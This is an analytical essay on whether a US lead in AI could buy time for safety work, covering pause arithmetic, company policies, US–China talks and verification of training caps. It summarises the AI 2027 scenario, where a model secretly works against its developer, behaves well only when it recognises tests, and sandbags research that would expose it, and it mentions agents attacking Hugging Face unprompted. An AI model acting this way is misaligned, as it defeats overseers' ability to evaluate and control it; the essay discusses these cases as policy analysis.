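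Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: the United States might lose the race, it might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the AI. The danger of war could arise without any real change in military power, because governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Each side could overestimate its own strength or fear a sudden shift in the balance. Rendall and colleagues favour a response that includes safety research, which the United States would do on its own and share with rivals. They compare this to the Cold War, when Washington told the Soviet Union about technology that hinders the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing needs little trust, because neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI.

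Supporters of racing have good replies to some of this. China's public statements are weak evidence of what it might be doing in secret, and a government that waits for clear proof that China is racing might act too late. Safety researchers may also need better models, both to study and to help do the research, in which case slowing down would delay the solution as well as the danger. Some supporters think the worst outcome is an authoritarian state gaining permanent control over everyone else, and they would take considerable risks to prevent it.

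The reply about secrecy becomes more important if AGI comes later, because today's evidence about China's priorities will be out of date by then. But a longer timeline gives Washington more chances to notice a change, because a serious Chinese effort to race would require chips, power stations and datacentres on a scale that would be hard to hide for years. The United States could hold back now and speed up later if the evidence changed, provided it still had enough of a lead to react.

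In the 2013 model, a wider gap lets the leader be more careful, which gives supporters of an American lead another argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and could allow time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that he took for granted that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. The model also makes the second assumption, because its leader takes every precaution the gap allows. A government that sees no value in finishing second might instead preserve its whole lead.

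## What a lead is worth for safety

A government or company could also deliberately give up some of its lead to make its systems safer. In a lead-based safety strategy, the front-runner gets ahead, slows down when its systems become dangerous, uses the time to make them safe, and speeds up again before a rival catches up. The strategy appeals to people who fear Beijing and to people who fear the technology, but a lot has to go right for it to work.

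### The strategy step by step

The front-runner needs a real lead and has to know roughly how long it is. Six months is a fair estimate of the US lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months for unreleased models.

The front-runner then has to protect its models and methods from theft. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and doubts that US companies are on track to withstand a state's hackers. In *AI 2027*, China stays close through theft, with the Chinese company DeepCent working from stolen weights of an OpenBrain model and only two months behind by August 2027.

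The hardest decision is when to slow down. If a company stops too early, it uses up its lead studying fairly harmless models, but if it waits too long, it may already have lost control. The evidence could be unclear. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a company called OpenBrain has a new system, Agent-4, that secretly works against it. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity raise alarms when it thinks about deception, but they also raise false alarms. Agent-4 behaves well in tests because it can recognise them, since they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. To slow down, OpenBrain would have to give up part of its lead on the basis of this evidence.

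For a lead to help, someone must also have the authority to slow every company that could take the leader's place, and the extra time must produce better safety. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's research, including research on controlling AI, and deliberately underperforms on the work most likely to expose it. If a pause relied on such a system, people could become more confident even if safety had not improved.

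Finally, the leader has to resume in time and address the danger from the rival's AI. A careless rival can still build an unsafe system six months after the leader builds a safe one. The leader would have to share its safety methods, use its own AI to defend against the rival's, or get the rival to agree to limits.

### Versions of the plan

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. His plan for a "healthy lead" therefore assumed a short timeline, with about three years to build that lead.

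The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and builds up again from there. It can do this largely because the US government gives it other American companies' computing power. The White House draws up that plan before the two endings diverge, and it would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%. So even the hopeful ending needs the state to take over the compute of OpenBrain's domestic competitors, in addition to a two-month lead.

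Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, orders the options by how much political will they require:

| Plan | What it relies on | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | A lead secured by the US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company's own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly isn't interested | Very little, with limited compute |

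In Plan C, the company uses its few months to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety work. Greenblatt expects this handoff to be fast and possibly "janky". Plan B is far more comfortable, but the United States would have to at least double its present lead to reach the one-year minimum that plan requires.

Anthropic described a lead of that size in its May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028. In one, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, and China has nothing comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the US leaves gaps in its export controls and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that such a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety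 test results as of 2025.

Anthropic asks Washington to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips, stop them from copying American models and promote American AI abroad. It has a commercial interest in all three policies because it sells American AI. The paper is also vague about how a lead would make AI safer. It says democracies would get "breathing room" to set rules and more leverage over Beijing, but it doesn't propose that anyone slow down.

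Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed that four months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He called today's models a "gold mine" of such lessons and argued that "an extra year or two" spent on them could greatly reduce the risk.

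Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" over China, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He accepted that the size of that lead limits how much they can slow down, as Kumari (2026) noted in *AI slow down*.

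In November, Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and again rejected a full pause. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. If Beijing refused any deal, Lifland would have the United States develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down too. His main disagreement with Amodei is about how hard the safety problem is, which matters because a large lead could provide a year or two to solve it, but no realistic lead could provide a decade.

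### How long a pause could last

Today's lead would allow only a short pause. Let *L* be the lag in months and *m* the margin the leader wants to keep. If the rival continues at its usual speed, the leader can pause for at most *L* − *m* months. With a lag of four to eight months and a margin of two, that limit is two to six months. None of these authors sets out the arithmetic in this form.

Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the delay over a longer period but doesn't add to it. A leader willing to give up four months of its lead could stop for four months or work at half speed for eight, and would reach the next milestone four months late either way. To get Amodei's extra year or two while keeping a two-month margin, the United States would need a lead of 14 to 26 months. That is slightly more than the lead Anthropic hoped for in May and several times the current lead.

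AI could lengthen the lead by speeding up research. If it multiplies the leader's research speed by *f* for *t* months while the rival's speed stays the same, the lead grows by (*f* − 1)*t* months of the rival's work. Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Six months at that ratio would add 5.4 months to the lead. If AI speeds up both sides, the lead's growth depends on the ratio of their speedups. In the *AI 2027* story, AI multiplies OpenBrain's progress by 25 and DeepCent's by 10 in August 2027, so the lead grows by 1.5 months every month.

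This is an argument for saving the pause until late in the acceleration, when the lead is longest. But that is also when the systems are most dangerous and a theft does the most damage. A rival that steals the newest weights almost eliminates its lag that day. At *f* = 1.9, the leader would then need nearly seven months to rebuild a six-month lead, assuming no further thefts.

The US lead has so far shown no sign of growing this fast. If Parrack's figure had held steady at 1.9, the Chinese lag would have grown by almost 11 months over the past year, but it shrank from about eight months to about six. Chinese developers seem to have made up the difference by copying. The figure may describe the future better than the present, because compute produces more research as AI takes over more of the work.

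On the other hand, *L* − *m* understates the possible pause if a slower leader also slows its follower. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. It expects that limiting US companies' compute would shrink their lead but not eliminate it. If US companies released models later, the true gap would probably stay about the same, because Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to learn from.

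If US companies stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones, a rival six months behind could keep learning from those until it had nearly caught up. A pause in training would therefore slow Chinese developers mostly once they were close to catching up. Withholding finished models would affect them sooner.

A leader can also slow down by using some of its chips for something else. By Parrack's figures, a US company could match its Chinese rival's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top US developers' 16-fold advantage in compute gives them a lead of about 13 months, before accounting for any copying. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so giving up half their compute would set them back a little over three months, or about half of today's lead.

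### A country's lead and a company's lead

The analysis so far treats the United States as one developer. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. If a company has to keep a two-month margin, a seven-week lead leaves it no time to pause. If it pauses anyway, the first company to overtake it will almost certainly be American.

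Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with a lead-based strategy, since a pause by a company that isn't ahead mostly changes who builds the dangerous system. But the new promise is much weaker than the old one, because Anthropic will rarely have a significant lead when the leader changes every seven weeks, and the company itself would judge whether it had one.

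By the summer, many people in the industry wanted someone else to slow them all down. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that AI companies wanted government-backed guidance applying the same rules to everyone at once. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. A rule that binds every American company would let them use the country's six-month lead to slow down, rather than one company's seven-week lead.

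A slowdown may need only a few companies to agree. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says that Anthropic and OpenAI have pulled far enough ahead that other companies would struggle to catch them. Both have agreed to take in outside evaluators, which would let each check whether the other was slowing down. But they would still have to watch Google, Meta and xAI, so their agreement would need a law behind it to last very long.

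Anthropic has also taken smaller steps alone. In November it said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These steps are useful practice, but they also suggest that a company acting alone expects to be able to give up little time.

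### What safety rules cost

David Sacks argued against giving up any of the lead, saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", 80,000 Hours reports. Scott Alexander had already answered this kind of argument in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He found that the main American safety bills would require companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guessed that the tests would cost a company about $25 million, while training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delays would bring the total to about 1% of training costs, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules.

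Alexander reckoned that the United States had ten times China's compute, worth one to two years of lead, and that the rules would reduce this to about 9.8 times. His figures also give the cost in time, if each equal multiple of compute is worth the same number of months:

| Change | Lead lost if tenfold compute is worth one year | If it is worth two years |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 3 days | 6 days |
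| Rules add 10% | 15 days | 30 days |
| Ten rules each add 10% | 5 months | 10 months |
| Chip sales cut the advantage from 10-fold to 2-fold | 8 months | 17 months |

The last row reflects Alexander's complaint that some of the people most worried about safety rules also support selling advanced chips to China, which would shrink the US lead far more. He thinks safety rules have so little effect on the lead that it could even be positive, because requirements to protect model weights also keep out Chinese spies, and devices that let governments track chips would make smuggling harder. Parrack adds that accidents also cause delays, since OpenAI had lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A more careful company might lose no time overall.

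This is a convincing defence of the rules Congress and the states were debating in 2025, but a much weaker defence of those Amodei proposed a year later. His November outline would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese companies kept their pace and observed no waiting period, the second delay would use up most of a six-month lead. The rule is meant to cause delay, so its supporters can't also claim that it doesn't reduce the lead. They have to argue that using the time for safety is worth more than keeping it as a lead.

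### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

A government with a long lead may want a longer one. In *AI 2027*, US officials respond to the intelligence explosion by tightening export controls and drawing up plans to seize the trailing companies' datacentres, and they would rather extend the American lead than negotiate a treaty. Trump's public refusal to slow down in 2026 suggests this part of the story is right. A company has similar temptations, because the months it could spend on safety are also when it can charge the most for a model nobody else has.

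The best reply is that companies did slow down in 2026. But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain also changes course only after finding evidence against its own system. It is probably easier to require by law, in advance, that a lead be used for safety than to persuade whoever holds it to give it up when AGI is close. But the government has to want such a law, and the US government didn't at the end of 2026.

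Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the value of a lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model would outweigh China's factories, energy and engineers. This objection is stronger against the military case for a lead than against the safety case, because a pause only requires the rival to be some months away from building the same dangerous system. But Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all those other strengths, which is a problem for both cases.

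### Sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a rival could respond to a lead by attacking as well as by trying to catch up, a possibility the pause arithmetic leaves out. A state that saw a rival approaching AI dominance might ruin its training runs with cyberattacks, or bomb its datacentres if nothing else worked. If each side expects this, neither can safely try for dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

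If they are right, a long lead endangers the country that holds it, because it gives the rival more reason to attack. A pause wouldn't necessarily help, since Beijing could not easily tell whether a company had stopped to do safety work or was secretly training its next model. The attack might also come from the leader. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese datacentres if the American lead is threatened, while Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan.

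There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would work that well. Like the leader, an attacker would have trouble recognising the dangerous point, and it would have much less information. Destroying one datacentre doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. Bombing a site in America or China could start a nuclear war, so a threat to do it may not be believable. Cyberattacks are more plausible, but they would probably delay a project by weeks or months rather than end it. Fear of sabotage could still help if it made the leader more willing to let its rival see what it was doing.

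The risk of sabotage weakens the case for a very long lead as a safety measure. Extending the lead from six months to 18 gives the leader another year to work with, but only if the rival tolerates falling further behind.

### A 2027 lead and a 2032 lead

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the American lead may be shorter than it is now. Alexander thought China would probably solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s, after which the United States could no longer count on its advantage in compute for "breathing room". But people would also have about five more years to prepare. Lawfare makes this case for a longer wait of a decade, which it argues would bring progress in technical safety and in building trust between governments, and would make desperate measures to win by 2027 unnecessary.

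Both effects can be measured in months. Suppose the leader reaches the dangerous point in 2027 with a six-month lead and 12 months of work left to make AGI safe. Keeping two months as a margin, it could pause for four months and would be eight months short. Now suppose that by 2032 the lead has fallen to three months, so the leader can pause for only one. It would be four months short if five years of preparation had cut the remaining work to five months, but 10 months short if 11 months of work remained. Waiting helps when preparation shortens the remaining work by more than the lead shrinks.

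In this example, five years of preparation would have to save more than three months at the end, which seems easy. It could still fail to, because some safety work is impossible until researchers have models capable of the behaviour they want to study, as Amodei argued about 2023. If the models of 2032 differ greatly from those of 2027, much of what researchers learn in between may not apply to them, and the last few months would matter most. But today's agents already deceive people and break into computers, so the next five years of research should be more useful than the last five.

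Better security could also make up for a shorter lead. If there is an even chance that a rival steals the weights, a six-month lead with a two-month margin allows a four-month pause half the time and no pause otherwise, which averages two months. A secure four-month lead with the same margin always allows a two-month pause. Five years is long enough to rebuild datacentres to protect against spies, which companies can't do by 2027.

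The years before AGI could also make a pause easier to arrange. In late 2026, embedded evaluators were new and waiting periods were an experiment at one company. By 2032, both could be routine legal requirements, and officials could have used them on several generations of models and learned to recognize a real warning. None of this would happen automatically, and a country that spent the five years only on faster development would reach AGI with a shorter lead and little benefit from the delay.

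Later AGI would help safety most if Lifland is right that the safety problem needs many years of work. Five extra years could then be a large part of what is needed, while the difference between a three-month and a six-month lead would hardly matter. If the problem needs only a few months of work, all of which must be done on the final systems, the longer lead in 2027 would be better. If China were ahead by 2032, an American pause would not protect anyone from the Chinese system, and Beijing would decide whether to slow down.

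## What the two governments could agree, and how it could be verified

A US law can slow American AI companies, but slowing Chinese ones too would take an agreement with Beijing. The two governments have talked about AI on and off since 2024. By early December 2026 they had agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. According to Washington, they had also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions. They had not agreed to limit how fast or how far either side develops AI.

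### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI after they met in San Francisco in 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about US restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

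Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed in principle to hold talks on it. In Washington that September, the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

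On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Later reports did not list this exchange among the results of the next summit.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content,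 timetable or method.

A fourth meeting was due at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026), published ten days before the summit. Tariffs seemed likely to take up much of the meeting, because the Shenzhen meeting had left the tariff cuts and the trade truce unsettled.

### How the two accounts differ

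The White House said in September that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept using "artificial intelligence". The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to check American claims of agreement against China's account.

That check gives a weaker result for the military understanding. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the understanding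 appeared in no written statement. Bessent's wording is also ambiguous, since "any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions". A commander who approved a whole operation but left each strike to software would comply with the second phrase but not the first.

Human involvement can also mean very little. CNN reported in September that a chatbot had led a US intelligence analyst to misidentify a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, according to 央视新闻 (CCTV News). American forces were reportedly preparing to board the ship when an officer took a second look at the report. Humans were involved throughout, but the mistake was caught because one of them doubted the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the rules define which decisions humans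 must make.

It is unclear whether the incident channel works yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood it was already running, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, raised the more basic problem that most governments have no AI department to call.

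On slowing AI development, Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi was more guarded, saying both countries had a responsibility to develop and manage AI for good and to keep it under human control. That position is compatible with developing AI at full speed. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that both leaders had resisted calls from the US technology sector for a slower pace. Such public appeals that year included an open letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei's essay in September.

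Beijing also objects to agreements that leave it out. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that when the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in this field. China might still join a deal as a founding member, but probably not one that Washington writes with its allies first.

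### A ladder of possible agreements

Possible agreements range from a phone call to a complete halt in AI development. Stricter agreements would reduce the danger more, but they require each side to give up more and need much closer verification.

| Agreement | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | What each side must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of incidents | Secrecy about its companies' failures | The same | Very little |
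| Shared testing | Some knowledge of its best models and tests | Some control over when its models come out | That developers test the model they release |
| Limits on particular uses | Speed in military operations | The same | Who or what makes a decision inside a secret system |
| Caps on training | The advantage of having more chips | Secrecy about its chips and data centres | Chips, data centres and workloads |
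| A halt | Its lead in new models, and future revenue | The chance to overtake | All of this, plus small clusters and research |

Warnings take little effort and could prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose a swarm of AI agents escapes from an American company and attacks Chinese hospitals, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agents. But a government that receives no warning can't tell whether there was no incident or the other side hid one.

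Testing is harder to share equally. The US government already downloads and tests Chinese open-weight models without permission, while Chinese officials can't do the same with closed American models. Neither side would give up much by exchanging only testing methods, but the United States would give up more than China if the exchange included access to unreleased models. Some of the tests themselves are also sensitive, since a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon shows what a weapon-maker needs to know.

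Limits on military use are the hardest to inspect, because no government will let a rival examine the software in its command systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding. The nuclear pledge may hold without inspection, because leaders rarely want a machine to start a war for them. But Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

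The most detailed proposal for a cap is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the research institute MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitored runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-V3, the best Chinese model of 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so new models would have to be trained with less computation than that. The treaty would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence. It would therefore come close to halting AI development, though people could keep using existing AI applications. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

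### Bargaining when one side is ahead

The design of a limit on AI capabilities determines whether the leader keeps its lead. If both countries accept the same ceiling at the leader's present level, a follower six months behind reaches it six months later and the lead disappears. If each country stops where it is, the follower stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. When the gap is only a month, the two designs have nearly the same effect, so the governments have much less to argue about.

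Some simple arithmetic makes this more precise. Suppose a race ends in disaster 20% of the time and an agreement reduces that to 5%. A disaster is worth 0 to both sides and all the benefits of AGI are worth 1. If the leader has a chance *p* of winning the race, racing is worth 0.8*p* to the leader and 0.8(1 − *p*) to the follower. An agreement that gives the leader a share *s* of the benefits is worth 0.95*s* to the leader and 0.95(1 − *s*) to the follower. Both sides prefer the agreement if

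0.84*p* ≤ *s* ≤ 0.84*p* + 0.16.

If the two sides are equally likely to win, both would accept a deal that gives the leader a share of 42% to 58%. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the range is 67% to 83%. Both ranges are 16 points wide, so a close race leaves no more room for a deal than a lopsided one. A close race does make equal terms acceptable to both sides, which helps because such terms are easier to write and to defend at home. In this example, an even split satisfies both sides only while the leader's chance of winning is below about 59%.

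A disadvantage of a narrow gap is that, if testers dispute its size, the two governments are more likely to disagree about their chances of winning. If the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning while the follower thinks its own chance is 50%, the leader demands at least 67% and the follower at least 42%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so no split satisfies both. A later AGI date could make such disagreements worse, because each side has more years in which it might believe it is ahead.

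The leader might still accept poor terms if winning is worth less than it seems. In "Contain and Verify", Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues that building powerful AI first doesn't stop the other country from building it later. The winner would still have to contain its rival, and he argues that the conditions that make containment possible would also support a deal to call off the race. He proposes that both countries limit their AI development, verify each other's compliance and strengthen the world's defences against powerful AI. One objection is that the limits would eventually have to cover every country. Another is that there may be no effective defence against an AI far more capable than people.

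### What SALT I does and doesn't show

The first strategic arms limitation talks (SALT I) are the best-known evidence for the claim that near-parity makes agreement easier. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the numbers of American and Soviet strategic weapons. The United States was far ahead, and Moscow refused. By the time formal talks opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based long-range missiles, and the two countries signed agreements in May 1972.

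The interim agreement on offensive weapons allowed the Soviet Union more land-based launchers than the United States, about 1,600 to 1,054. Washington accepted this because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Each side could therefore believe that it had not lost. The United States and China could make a similar trade if one had more chips and the other had more electricity or factories.

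China's nuclear diplomacy also supports the claim. In 2019 and 2020 Trump pressed Beijing to join arms talks with Russia, and Beijing refused, citing the huge gap between its arsenal and the American and Russian ones. When Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, KJZZ reported. But the Soviet Union signed the partial nuclear test ban in 1963, when it was well behind the United States. That treaty limited testing but not the size of either arsenal, so a large gap may rule out caps and freezes but still allow narrower agreements.

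SALT I is an imperfect model for an AI agreement. It limited launchers, and satellites could count missile silos and watch for submarines under construction. But the treaty did not stop either side from improving its missiles, and both soon fitted more warheads to them. An AI agreement that counted data centres but allowed better algorithms would have a more serious version of the same flaw, because the algorithms may be the main source of danger.

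Nuclear parity was fairly stable because once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, a few hundred extra missiles made little difference. A small lead in AI could grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research, so neither side can be sure that today's parity will last until next year. Unlike the missiles, which belonged to governments, most frontier models and chips belong to private companies. Washington would be promising to limit products that earn those companies tens of billions of dollars.

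### Export controls as something to trade

If near-parity makes an agreement easier to reach, tighter export controls could make one harder by widening the gap. But Washington could also offer to loosen the controls as part of a deal. China wants chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory and access to foreign data centres, while the United States wants limits on dangerous AI and permission to verify compliance. So far Washington has kept the two issues separate. Greer called advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the September talks, according to ABP Live.

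Washington would gain few concessions by offering China Nvidia's H200. Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders" from China for the chip, and Beijing has held back approval for most of those already in Hong Kong. Beijing would be more interested in better chips or in the machines to make its own. The machines would be harder for Washington to take back, because chips go out of date within a few years, but a lithography machine can help a Chinese factory for a decade or more.

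China could end inspections almost immediately, but the United States couldn't recover chips it had already delivered. Washington could reduce this risk by selling in instalments. If it released 50,000 chips each quarter and stopped when inspections stopped, China would gain at most 50,000 chips by cheating after a delivery, and would lose all later deliveries. Chips sold this way would also be the easiest to monitor, because inspectors would know their serial numbers and where they were supposed to be.

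Export controls make it harder to get an accurate count of China's chips. If Beijing declared every chip in the country, it would expose hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips and the companies that bought them. Washington would probably have to promise not to seize those chips or punish their owners, because otherwise China's first declaration would almost certainly be false. It would be hard to persuade Congress to accept such a promise.

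The offer will lose value as Chinese factories improve. Bessent says they are "probably many years behind", and if he is right, the controls will still be worth trading in 2030 but may not be by the late 2030s. Someone who thinks an agreement is essential should therefore want to trade the controls away before they lose their value, while someone who expects AGI soon and trusts the American lead has more reason to keep them. Trump has moved towards keeping them. He said after Shenzhen that he would accept selling China no chips, though he warned that China would then make its own.

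### How inspectors would check a cap

An agreement to limit training can fail even if both sides want it, because each fears the other will cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) starts from the premise that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on how well each side can check compliance. Checking would take four steps.

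Inspectors would begin by counting chips. TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips outside China and three companies make most of the memory, so inspectors could compare those companies' sales records with what each country declares. Chinese chips are harder to count, because outsiders would have to estimate how many wafers SMIC processes and what share of the chips on them work. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s. If the true figure were 20% higher, the equivalent of about 176,000 H100s would go uncounted, enough to complete a 10²⁴-operation run in about four hours at 40% of peak speed.

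Next they would have to find the chips. Large data centres need substations, cooling equipment and new buildings, which satellites and electricity records can reveal. How much a country could hide depends on the size of the training run that an agreement forbids. At 40% of peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations in a year. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic draws about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so a secret run lasting a year would need:

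| Size of the secret run (operations) | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 0.13 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 13 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 130 megawatts |

Satellites might well spot the largest of these clusters, but the smallest would fit in an ordinary office building. MIRI's draft therefore requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it in a monitored facility. That threshold fits the cap of 10²⁴ operations, which 16 H100s would need about five years to reach. But it would cover many universities and small companies, and satellites could not find those that failed to register.

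Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, where they could match serial numbers, seal racks and install cameras. They would also need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles provides a precedent. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk around the clock for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. AI chips would be harder to monitor this way because they are small enough to fit in a pocket, while the missiles were several metres long.

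The last step, checking what the chips are doing, is the least developed. In training, thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model can answer customers on a few chips at a time. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips. The chips could still serve customers, but training a model across the groups would be very slow. Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less reliable, because models spend much of that training generating answers, as they do for customers.

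Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct test in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model's weights as training proceeds and keeps records of the data. Inspectors pick some stretches of the run at random, repeat them on trusted hardware and see whether they get the same weights. If the developer falsified a fraction *f* of the stretches and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is

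1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

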